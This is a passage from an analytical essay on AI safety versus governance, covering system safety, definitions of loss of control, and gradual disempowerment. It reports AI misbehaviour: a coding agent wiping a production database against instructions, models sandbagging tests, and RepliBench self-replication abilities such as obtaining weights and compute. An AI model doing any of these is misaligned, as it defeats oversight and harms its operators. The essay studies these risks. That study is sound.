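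A defence outside the model can be purely technical. Engineers can improve an email scanner, for example, without a lawyer. Governance is involved when someone has to decide who pays for the scanner, who must report misuse, or who is liable when the defences fail. Narayanan and Kapoor think society does not yet have good answers about liability.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to testing. Its framework has three layers, which are capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For misinformation, testers would first check how often a system produces false statements. They would then study what happens when people use it, for example whether users believe what they read. Finally, they would look for wider effects, such as a loss of trust in public media. According to a summary of the framework in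 *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), capability tests can give early signs of harm but are not enough to establish it.

Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the most direct connection to governance. It draws on system safety, an engineering discipline with decades of experience in software-controlled systems such as aircraft. Nancy Leveson, one of the discipline's pioneers, teaches that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A reliable component can cause an accident if people use it in the wrong setting, and an unreliable one may do no harm if something else catches its mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also argues that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

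One of Dobbe's examples is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's automated control system could not identify a crossing lorry and was not designed to, and that the car's design allowed drivers to stop paying attention for long periods. Better cameras might have helped, but a manufacturer or a regulator might also have helped by limiting where drivers could use Autopilot.

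System safety engineers look for such problems before an accident by treating any person or machine that makes decisions as a controller. A controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to affect the situation, feedback about what is happening, and an adequate model of the process it controls. Dobbe applies this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud after using a risk classification system. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The system could affect the families because officials acted on its results, but it relied on illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards and did not account for what a false accusation would do to a household.

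In Dobbe's view, a proper analysis would have produced a safety requirement that ruled out unjustified accusations, which in the Dutch legal system would have meant due process and a way to challenge decisions. The right of appeal would then have been a safety mechanism, like a brake. Neither lawyers nor engineers could have found the whole problem alone, which is a strong reason for them to analyse a system together.

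*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes a similar criticism of the first full International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts. The report includes system safety among the ways to manage risk, but Dobbe complains that its executive summary leaves this out and that the report concentrates on technical fixes. He wants engineers to include social and institutional factors in their analysis from the start.

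Dobbe's method works best when people know what a system is for. An analyst can list the ways a benefits system might ruin a family, but nobody can do this for every use of a general-purpose model. He takes this as evidence against such models and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Companies are releasing them anyway, so governments still need a way to judge a model before they know how people will use it.

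Lazar and Nelson (2023) made the political version of the sociotechnical argument in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*. They noted that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current products, and that the UK had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models. They argued that the usual technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of AI. Four months later, Lazar co-organised a workshop that brought together safety researchers and people working on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). The workshop joined safety with ethics, but the argument also extends to governance, because laws and institutions affect how people use AI and are therefore among the causes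 of harm that sociotechnical researchers have to study.

### What the model itself can reveal

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use. He thinks people have to work out which level suits each problem, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

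This reply is strongest for dangerous abilities. Testers don't need to know who will use a model to find out whether it can break into a well-defended network. The result matters even more if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it, because the developer then can't control how people use it. The tests still involve some context, such as which tools the model has, but testers can choose that context.

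A model's goals may also be dangerous in many settings. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gives what he calls a standard argument for alignment research. Very capable AI systems might try to do things that nobody wants, and developers who can control what their systems try to do are less likely to cause such a disaster. This would be true even without new laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this. They want red teams to give early warning of what attackers could do with the latest models, which requires testing them. So the disagreement is partly about what a test result means. A test can show that a model is able to carry out an attack, but the amount of harm also depends on who can get the model and how good the defences are. Someone can therefore specialise in testing models without studying law, but a government that sets a release rule needs both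 the test results and the information about access and defences.

### How each field affects the value of the other

Dafoe points out that governance and safety work can partly substitute for each other. This matters most in a race, because companies or countries that believe only one of them can win have a strong incentive to neglect safety.

Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster happens only if a developer rushes a release (a 50% chance) and the safety methods then fail (a 20% chance). The overall risk is 10%. Halving the failure rate would lower the risk by 5 percentage points. But if an agreement between developers had already halved the chance of a rushed release, the same improvement would lower the risk by only 2.5 points. The value of a safety project therefore depends on what is happening in governance, and a funder that looks only at safety could misjudge that value by a factor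 of two.

When safety and governance work complement each other, as verification methods and international agreements do, either may be worth very little without the other. Dafoe adds that understanding competition better could help safety researchers choose which problems to work on.

Dafoe thinks the need for collaboration depends on where the risk comes from. If the main danger is a single superintelligent system that appears soon, it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it. If AI is more like the combustion engine, many of its effects will come from changes that no single person or company controls. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, new kinds of warfare and climate change, and it would be hard to blame any one engineer for them. People who expect this from AI have more reason to bring in social scientists and policymakers. Dafoe gives weight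 to both views and recommends a broad range of work. This is a reason to have funders who can compare safety and governance projects, but it doesn't require each researcher to do both.

Critch proposes, more specifically, that technical researchers should make future rules feasible. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he asks them to anticipate what society will demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years. He adds that companies can help by meeting a demand themselves, which is evidence that their competitors could too.

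Requirements for a whole society can be technically much harder to meet than the ordinary requirements for a product. Critch imagines an operation that AI systems will perform a million times and that must never cause a particular disaster. To be even 55% confident that all million are safe, someone would need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one on average. A company might accept a far lower figure for its own use of the system.

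Commenting on Critch's post, Daniel Filan objected that not every demand for governance deserves to succeed. Established companies may capture a regulator and get rules that are lenient towards them and strict towards new competitors. People may also write rules for an activity they don't understand. Technical research that made such rules easier to enforce could do harm, so Filan wants researchers to support only legitimate demands. Someone has to judge which demands are legitimate, and machine-learning researchers have no special training in this. Filan's objection is therefore a reason for technical researchers to talk to people in governance, including those who work on the questions of legitimacy that Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave outside AI safety.

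In comments on the same post, Christiano says he considers improving institutions one of the most important ways to make the world better, but he expects that most of this work won't look like AI research, and he doesn't think computer scientists are the best people to do it. Critch's proposal is compatible with such a division of labour. An engineer can build a verification method that a regulator will need in ten years and leave others to write the law. But the engineer has to discuss with them what the law is likely to require, or may spend ten years on the wrong method.

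### Sharing problems without merging the fields

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh take a middle position in the argument about safety and ethics. They describe four ways the two sides can deal with their differences. People can try to discredit the other side, refuse to discuss the disagreement, or share conferences and committees while keeping their work separate, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence. They prefer the fourth option, critical bridging, in which people set out where they disagree and look for work they can still do together.

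Bridging could mean connecting communities, reconciling moral and political worldviews, or working on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for working on the same problems, partly because studying how to connect communities or worldviews would need sociological or anthropological research that they had not done. They also think this shared work may bring the communities closer over time. They haven't shown that the other kinds of bridging would fail.

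One shared problem in their survey of papers is unreliable benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Test questions can leak into training data, for example, and make a model look better than it is. Ethics researchers care about this mostly because it can hide unfair results, and safety researchers because it can hide weak performance or dangerous abilities. They could fix the benchmark together without agreeing on which harm is worse. But the lack of ways to contest an automated decision comes up almost only in ethics papers, and AI systems that improve themselves come up almost only in safety papers.

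The approach should work at least as well for safety and governance, since the two fields began with many of the same people and concerns. Their researchers have less need to reconcile worldviews, and their main difficulty is probably that they have different skills. In many of the cases above, the useful contact was also about a particular problem, such as checking compliance with a treaty or giving families a way to appeal. People who reject the Safety Conception because they want a narrower meaning of "safety" could still work with others on these problems.

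Even if safety and governance specialists divide a problem between them, each side needs information from the other. Suppose a government wants to ban the release of models above a certain level of danger. Its lawyers choose the level, and its engineers build a test. If the test misses one dangerous model in five, the lawyers may want a lower limit or a second test, but they need the engineers to tell them about the errors. The engineers need to know whether the law treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm, because reducing one often means accepting more of the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that issues between safety and ethics can be overlooked when each side keeps to its own part. The same could happen here if the government paid for the test from a technical budget and the law from a policy budget, and nobody was responsible for making sure the test and the law worked together.

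## Loss of control and the case for narrow terms

People who want narrow terms think that different problems need different methods, and that when one term covers them all, researchers can no longer tell from it what to measure. If a "safe" AI model is one that lends fairly, a researcher can give it loan applications that differ only in the applicant's background and compare its decisions. If "safe" also includes staying under human control, the researcher has to find out whether the model could keep running after its operators had tried to shut it down. The two tests need different skills, and an average of their scores would be no use to a bank or a government.

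*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported two early versions of this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, wanted one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure banks' AI systems lend fairly. He thought "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that has long focused on existential risk, asked people to name their specific concern, such as deepfakes. He guessed that "safety" would not get much broader before people started using other words.

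Both men were separating extinction risk from problems such as bias, not safety from governance. Part of their argument also applies to safety and governance, because testing a model and drafting a treaty take different methods. But Yudkowsky defines his category by its aim, keeping AI from killing everyone, and that could require both kinds of work. He has written about the possible need for airstrikes on AI data centres, which is a proposal about what states should do. Someone could accept everything he said about names and still put the technical and political work on extinction in one field.

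Alondra Nelson, Lazar's co-author on the *Science* article, disputed the history, telling Albergotti that early work on AI safety had always used a broad definition and that the people trying to narrow the term were the ones changing it.

### How the meaning of "safety" widened

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) examines the widening without deciding whether it is good or bad. Concept creep is the psychologist Nick Haslam's name for the gradual widening of a harm-related concept. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone with less power. The concept widened vertically, to milder cases, when people began to include single or unintended acts, and horizontally, to new kinds of cases, when they included adults at work and abuse online.

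Fearnley and Habli claim that the concept of safety has widened. They start from its definition in safety science, the engineering discipline behind international standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 26262 for cars. In this discipline, a system is safe if it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The acceptable level of risk varies between industries and uses. Harm to health traditionally means bodily injury or severe psychological damage.

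Biased hiring software is an example of horizontal creep, because governments and research institutes now count bias as a safety problem even though it doesn't injure anyone or damage property. A chatbot that leaves a user anxious is an example of vertical creep, because the harm is to health but milder than the injuries safety engineers used to count. Fearnley and Habli cite a study in which more than a third of participants who regularly talked to character-based chatbots ended up in a worse mental state. Some researchers now want safety tests to cover emotional wellbeing.

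Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the change to the technology. Older systems mostly followed fixed rules and did one job, which limited the harm they could do. A chatbot adapts to each user and can discuss almost any topic and reach millions of people.

Proponents of a broad definition of "safety" see two benefits. Risk assessors may notice more of the ways a system can cause harm and how those harms interact. Safety cases may also become clearer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safety" can mean many things, a developer has more reason to specify which harms it has addressed and for whom. But this benefit depends on developers choosing to be specific, and a vague term also makes it easier for them not to be.

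A broad definition of safety can cause conflict inside the field about what belongs there, and it can overload the term. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli also mention "safetywashing", which means presenting a gain in a model's general ability as a gain in safety. For instance, a more capable model may score better on a "safety" quiz because it knows more, without being any harder to misuse.

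They also ask whether preventing AI from eroding democratic norms is a matter of safety or of political governance, and suggest that many such problems belong to both. Even so, they think an imperfect distinction may be worth keeping because it helps people decide who is responsible for what and which methods to use. This is a reason to keep separate terms and divide the work, but not necessarily to have separate fields.

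Their conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is safety science, loss of control is itself a case of horizontal creep. This is awkward for anyone who wants to keep "AI safety" narrow to protect work on loss of control, because on this account that work helped broaden the term. Yudkowsky would presumably start from the small group who used "AI safety" for catastrophic risks before ChatGPT, and treat bias as a later addition. Nelson's baseline includes bias from the beginning.

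It is also debatable whether loss of control is a new type of harm. If an AI system killed people, that would be a traditional harm to health. The differences are mainly the cause and the lack of past accidents to learn from. Fearnley and Habli partly anticipate this objection when they point out that existential risk includes the loss of human agency as well as death.

### What counts as loss of control

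Loss of control is a good test of whether narrow terms lead to better work, because it is much narrower than "safety" and several groups have tried to define it. We can't answer that question from the history of the word "safety".

The term "loss of control" is less precise than it looks. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper about using public information to detect loss of control, quotes an AI policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". It technically covers a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails.

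Definitions of loss of control differ, first, on whether people can recover from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the successor to the report that Dobbe criticised, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that this left it unclear whether cases where recovery is very difficult and expensive would count. The new wording includes them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses the older phrase.

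Stix and her colleagues at Apollo Research prefer three degrees of loss of control to a single cutoff. The mildest, "deviation", covers harm that is fairly easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

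Loss of control can also be active, where an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, or passive, where people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising control themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on the active kind and covers the passive kind only in a footnote and part of its discussion of human autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is narrower still, covering only cases that no human intended and in which the AI system seeks power. Its reason is that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is only unpredictable.

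*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the term much more broadly. It distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against its controllers, from accidental loss of control. The accidental kind includes gradual disempowerment and AI agents competing for energy or money so quickly that they exhaust the supply before anyone can step in. The distinction is meant to guide responses, because an automatic cut-off, like a circuit breaker, may be enough to stop the runaway competition, but an adversary calls for a response that can escalate.

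Speed is a third point of difference. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), which applies methods from system safety, finds two patterns in earlier work: a quick, open takeover, and a slow build-up of threats and weaknesses until something triggers the loss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers a gradual process more likely.

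At the broad end, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control in terms of setting and achieving goals. By that definition, people can lose some control to AI systems far below superintelligence, and this has been possible for a long time. The definition may help explain how people lose control, but it is probably too broad to serve as a warning.

The choice of definition determines which events count, as the four invented cases below show.

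| Event | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Stix and colleagues | *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions, and staff stop it within minutes | Doesn't count | Deviation | Outside its scope |
| A power-seeking system escapes, and getting rid of it means closing much of the internet for weeks | Counts | Bounded loss of control | Within its scope |
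| Someone deliberately releases a system that does the same damage | Counts | Bounded loss of control | Outside its scope |
| Officials slowly come to depend on AI until they can no longer govern without it | Left to other parts of the report | Outside their scope | Outside its scope |

The first case resembles a real one that Stix and colleagues mention, in which a coding system wiped a production database after its user told it not to change anything. They note that a looser definition, such as the one in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, could already cover events like this. They worry that a vague term will lead people to raise the alarm over minor failures and to overlook real warning signs. Officials who hear about a "loss of control" every time a coding agent misbehaves may not react to a more serious case.

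### From a definition to a measurement

A narrow definition is useful to a researcher if it leads to a test. Researchers start with a scenario and work out what abilities an AI system would need for it to happen. They then build tests for those abilities and decide which result should trigger action.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for active loss of control. An AI system must be able to undermine control, tend to do so, and operate in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Each condition needs its own evidence, because a test of ability doesn't show what a model tends to do, and neither ability nor tendency shows whether it has access to, for example, a power grid.

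The UK AI Security Institute has published results for one such ability, self-replication. A self-replicating model would copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't control, so that switching off the original would no longer stop it. The model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and computing power, copy itself there and keep the copy running. The institute built a benchmark called RepliBench around these stages, which includes simplified versions of tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud provider.

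According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Results like these are a good argument for narrow terms because they track one ability over time and another laboratory could in principle check them. A general "safety" score could not have shown this change, and one that also included politeness and accuracy might have improved while the ability to self-replicate was growing.

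The institute cautions that the tasks are easier than their real-world counterparts, so success doesn't guarantee that a model could do the same outside the laboratory. The best models did well at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and keep the copies running. A real attempt would need every stage to work in order without anyone noticing. The institute also had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, so the figures don't show what later models can do.

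An average success rate can also be misleading when a model must succeed at every stage. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% at each of two later ones. The average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, the model completes all four only 7% of the time. If it can make 50 independent attempts without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one full success rises to about 98%. The same test result could therefore mean a small risk or a large one, depending on how closely people watch the system.

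The last step is to set a threshold, and technical work alone can't do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how hard it is to decide when a model is so likely to undermine control that safeguards should be mandatory. Even with an agreed threshold, it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed it, because abilities may combine in ways that nobody understands well. Better tests can reduce this uncertainty. A researcher can therefore use the narrow term to get from the scenario to the test, but how much risk to accept is still a question for governance.

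A threshold also has to allow for the chance that the test result is wrong. A model that deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, could make a dangerous ability look weak. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could do this when told to. It checked more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming on purpose, but it acknowledges that its monitoring might miss some cases.

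Stix and colleagues largely avoid the problem of measuring a system's abilities and tendencies. Because the role of both is still poorly understood, they recommend limiting what the system has the opportunity to do. They say people should decide whether it belongs in a high-stakes setting at all, which tools it needs, and what it may do with them, granting only the permissions its task requires. Although they have worked hardest on a precise definition of loss of control, they don't treat it as a purely technical problem. They call it a topic in technical AI governance, which sits on the boundary between the two fields.

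### Whether ordinary controls could be enough

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping control of AI does not require technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects will take decades to spread through the economy. If they are right, there is less reason to keep loss of control as a separate scientific problem.

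Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on distinguishing capability, which is what an AI system can do, from power, which is its ability to change its environment. They accept that capability will probably keep growing, but loss of control would also require systems to gain a great deal of power and use it against people's interests. Many alignment researchers expect very capable systems to gain power whatever anyone does, so they focus on what those systems will try to do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent systems from gaining that much power.

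They think existing methods can do much of this. Auditors can check a system before release, and monitors can watch for unusual behaviour. Engineers can make a system default to a safe state when it fails, or make its actions reversible. They can also apply the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives a user or program access only to what it needs. None of these methods requires anyone to prove that a model has the right goals or to approve its every action. Requiring approval for every action would be slow, and people would often approve actions without checking them.

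Stix and her colleagues also recommend the principle of least privilege, although they are far more worried about AI. The two groups therefore disagree less about what to do now than about whether limits on AI systems' permissions will last. Stix and her colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push companies and governments into giving AI systems wider permissions in more critical settings. They think society is very likely to face a threat of loss of control at some point. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to push the other way, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, and they want regulation where markets fail. They point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have tended to do badly. Cruise, for example, fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its licence.

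That example may not apply to rare disasters. Self-driving cars crash often enough for customers and regulators to compare companies. If a type of control failure happens once in twenty years, a careless company could look careful for nineteen of them. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise some exceptions. They leave out military AI, and accept that a very powerful company might do enormous damage before it went out of business. They also treat an AI agent that escapes and copies itself as a separate problem, under misalignment. These exceptions cover much of what people who study loss of control fear.

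The optimistic view also depends on a prediction that AI systems won't become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. The view would be weaker if AI became far better than people at persuasion. Researchers can test the prediction, so nobody should treat it as settled.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that much of the writing on superintelligence uses "intelligence" too loosely, and their whole argument depends on splitting the word into two concepts. Yet even with these more precise terms, they arrive at a mixture of engineering, computer security and regulation rather than a separate specialism.

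### Precise terms within one field

This suggests a more general objection to the case for narrow terms, which is that a field can define its terms narrowly without splitting in two. A doctor needs to know whether a patient has type 1 or type 2 diabetes because they have different causes and can need different treatment, but that distinction doesn't require two medical professions. Specialists use exact definitions while sharing much of their basic training, and they refer patients to one another.

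Safety science works in a similar way. It has a general standard for electronic systems and a more specific one for cars, and the engineers who use them still belong to the same discipline. People in other industries even manage with several meanings of "loss of control". Stix and colleagues found that in the nuclear sector, the term can refer to a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. These call for very different responses, but people in the industry can avoid confusion by saying which one they mean.

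The argument for narrow terms shows that researchers need separate names for separate problems, but not that they need separate conferences, funders or departments. Critch, for example, keeps the terms strictly apart while asking technical researchers to build tools for governance. The lawyers who draft health rules still train separately from doctors, so the comparison with medicine doesn't prove that safety and governance should merge.

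Someone who prefers separate fields can reply that exact names won't protect a subject's funding. As discussed earlier, reviewers in a merged field might favour whatever is easiest to measure, and both early theoretical work on safety and treaty plans could lose funding as a result.

The best evidence for this would be records of what a funder or company supported before and after it merged two programmes, but nobody seems to have published such records for safety and governance. There is some indirect evidence that measurement affects what people study. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method. Four of the 12 scenarios ended in human extinction, and they acknowledge that this outcome may be overrepresented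 because its economic cost is easy to calculate. The review wasn't about funding, but it shows how a reasonable demand for numbers can exclude a subject from analysis.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a related problem with benchmarks. It is easy to test whether a model can sort legal requests by area of law, but much harder to test whether it can prepare a good filing, which matters more to the profession. They think the AI community relies too much on the easier kind of test and therefore overestimates the practical effects of AI. This is evidence about what AI researchers pay attention to, and it comes from critics with a strong view of their own.

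Other evidence counts against the reply. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh complain that attention has concentrated on existential risk, perhaps overshadowing decades of engineering progress on robust and reliable systems. Existential risk is among the hardest things in the field to measure, so if they are right, researchers and the public don't always favour what is easy to measure, although grant reviewers still might.

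Separating the fields might not solve the problem, because the same drift can happen inside a narrow field. Laboratories can break self-replication into tasks and score them, but so far they can't do the same for a slow loss of control through dependence on AI. A safety field with its own budget could easily spend most of it on replication tests and leave the slower process to someone else. Funders could reserve part of the budget for work on the slower process, but they could do that in a merged field too.

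## Gradual disempowerment, a risk that crosses the boundary

The best-known account of this slower process is *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), the conference version of a longer paper published that January. Kulveit, Krueger and their colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever escaped, seized power or disobeyed its owner.

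The argument starts from why these systems serve people. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, which gives them some say over what companies produce. Ideas and customs survive only if people pay attention to them and pass them on, and a culture that left its members unable to work or feed themselves would not last. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and struggle to govern people who refuse to cooperate. So people have some influence even over institutions that don't aim to benefit them.

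AI could make companies, culture and the state much less dependent on people. A company that can get work done more cheaply with AI has less reason to employ people and, eventually, to let them make its decisions. If AI systems produce most news and entertainment, culture can change without having to suit human authors. A state that is funded by taxes from AI companies and uses AI for administration and policing has less reason to give citizens a say and can more easily resist their protests.

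When people lose influence in one system, they lose it faster in the others. For example, people who get rich from AI can pay for lobbying and media, and a public that admires automation is less likely to vote for laws that slow it. Each step could be a sensible decision by someone whose AI does what it should. A firm automates because its rivals have, and a ministry follows AI advice because the advice is usually better. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible and might even end in extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well and those in power might have no reason to provide them. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

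### A state that no longer lives on wages

A hypothetical state collects 100 units of tax a year: 80 from wages, 10 from AI-run firms and 10 from other sources. Twenty years later, it still collects 100, but 10 come from wages and 80 from AI-run firms. Its schools and clinics cost 15 units a year, and without them wages would fall by a quarter.

| Event | Annual revenue lost at the start | Annual revenue lost twenty years later |
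| --- | --- | --- |
| The government closes the schools and clinics | 20 | 2.5 |
| All workers strike for a month | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| A tenth of the AI-run firms move abroad | 1 | 8 |

At the start, the government would save 15 units and lose 20 by closing the schools and clinics, so even a selfish government would keep them open. Twenty years later, closing them would leave the government 12.5 units better off. By then, workers can no longer do much damage by striking, and AI-run firms can do a lot of damage by threatening to leave.

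People in this state can still vote, and a government that closed the schools might lose the next election. The government has lost only one of its reasons to listen to people. The example also keeps total revenue fixed. If AI raised revenue to 1,000 units, schools and clinics would cost 1.5% of the budget instead of 15%, so the government could afford them much more easily, even though it would have less need to provide them.

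*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state like this to countries that live mainly on oil income, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Its claim that most of their citizens live in abject poverty is too strong. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on public services but give citizens little say in government, which is arguably closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so a lot may depend on how strong a country's institutions are when its revenue changes. The paper proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Such a tax could pay for schools, but it would also make the state depend more on AI companies for its income.

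The example also assumes that the state can tax AI-run firms. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy where a foreign owner can take AI profits out of the country. Corporate tax raised almost nothing from these profits in the long run. A levy on AI revenue raised much more, and a withholding tax on the profits, with the proceeds handed back, did most to reduce inequality and to stop the foreign owner from gradually buying up domestic capital. The size of the profits was an assumption, so the ranking of the taxes is more informative than the amounts. A state that relied on the wrong tax could lose its revenue from wages and raise little to replace it.

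### How it differs from other risks

Gradual disempowerment can happen even if every AI system obeys its owner throughout, unlike a sudden loss of control. Nobody has to plan it, unlike a deliberate concentration of power such as a coup carried out with AI.

Ordinary unemployment is also different, because someone who loses a job can still vote, organise and perhaps find other work. People could also be prosperous but have no influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: humans must lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI does not by itself meet these conditions. But people could meet them while still holding elections and signing laws, if these no longer affected what happened.

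*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, caused by an extremely capable AI system, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In the paper's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance and fake media have destroyed trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents, markets crash, and governments can't coordinate a response.

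Gradual disempowerment resembles accumulative risk, but it needs neither a trigger nor a collapse. This makes it harder to notice, since there may never be a day when anything obviously goes wrong.

Kasirzadeh thinks the two kinds of risk need different oversight. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies that each monitor a sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She answers the objection that so many small effects can't be tracked by arguing that their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. That may be right, but she leaves open how to decide when the accumulated harm has become dangerous.

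### What engineers can build and what they can't

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to find out when AI adds to people's abilities and when it displaces their influence, where the tipping points are, and which interventions work. Much of this work is technical. Forecasters could look for trends in how organisations make decisions, and engineers could build AI systems that represent people's interests in negotiations or public consultations.

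Some researchers have tried to define influence precisely enough to use in software. One measure, called empowerment, captures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Suppose someone has four equally likely choices, each leading to a different outcome. Knowing the choice identifies the outcome, so the person's empowerment is two bits. If an assistant picks the outcome regardless of what the person does, empowerment falls to zero. A measure that only checked whether each outcome was still possible would miss this loss, because all four remain possible. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) applies empowerment to cases where an AI system that helps one person reduces a bystander's influence.

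*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) goes further and proposes giving an AI system the goal of increasing human power and sharing it fairly, where power means the ability to achieve many different goals. It does not investigate people's ability to affect how much power others have, which is a large part of politics.

Even a perfect measure wouldn't give anyone a right to be heard. An engineer can build an assistant that argues a tenant's case to a planning office, but the office must also have a duty to consider it. Legislatures have to decide whether AI systems may own property, how to tax the income they produce, and which decisions a human must make. Competing firms may also be unable to slow down unless a law or an agreement binds all of them.

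*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for RAND, makes two recommendations that depend on institutions. The first is to track over time how many members of "decisive coalitions", groups that can settle a decision, are human. The second is to test whether an organisation could go back to human decision-making, which means keeping enough people who know how to do the work.

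The first of these could be falsely reassuring. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people still elect representatives, but the representatives simply approve what AI systems recommend. Every member of the decisive coalition would still be human, so the measure would show no change. A test of reversibility would be more likely to reveal the problem. For example, officials might have to work without AI for a month and find that they couldn't draft a budget.

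### Attempts to measure it

The largest empirical study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is about individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the original gradual disempowerment paper.

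The study measures "situational disempowerment". A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. A person's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the study mainly counts conversations with the potential for such effects. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe".

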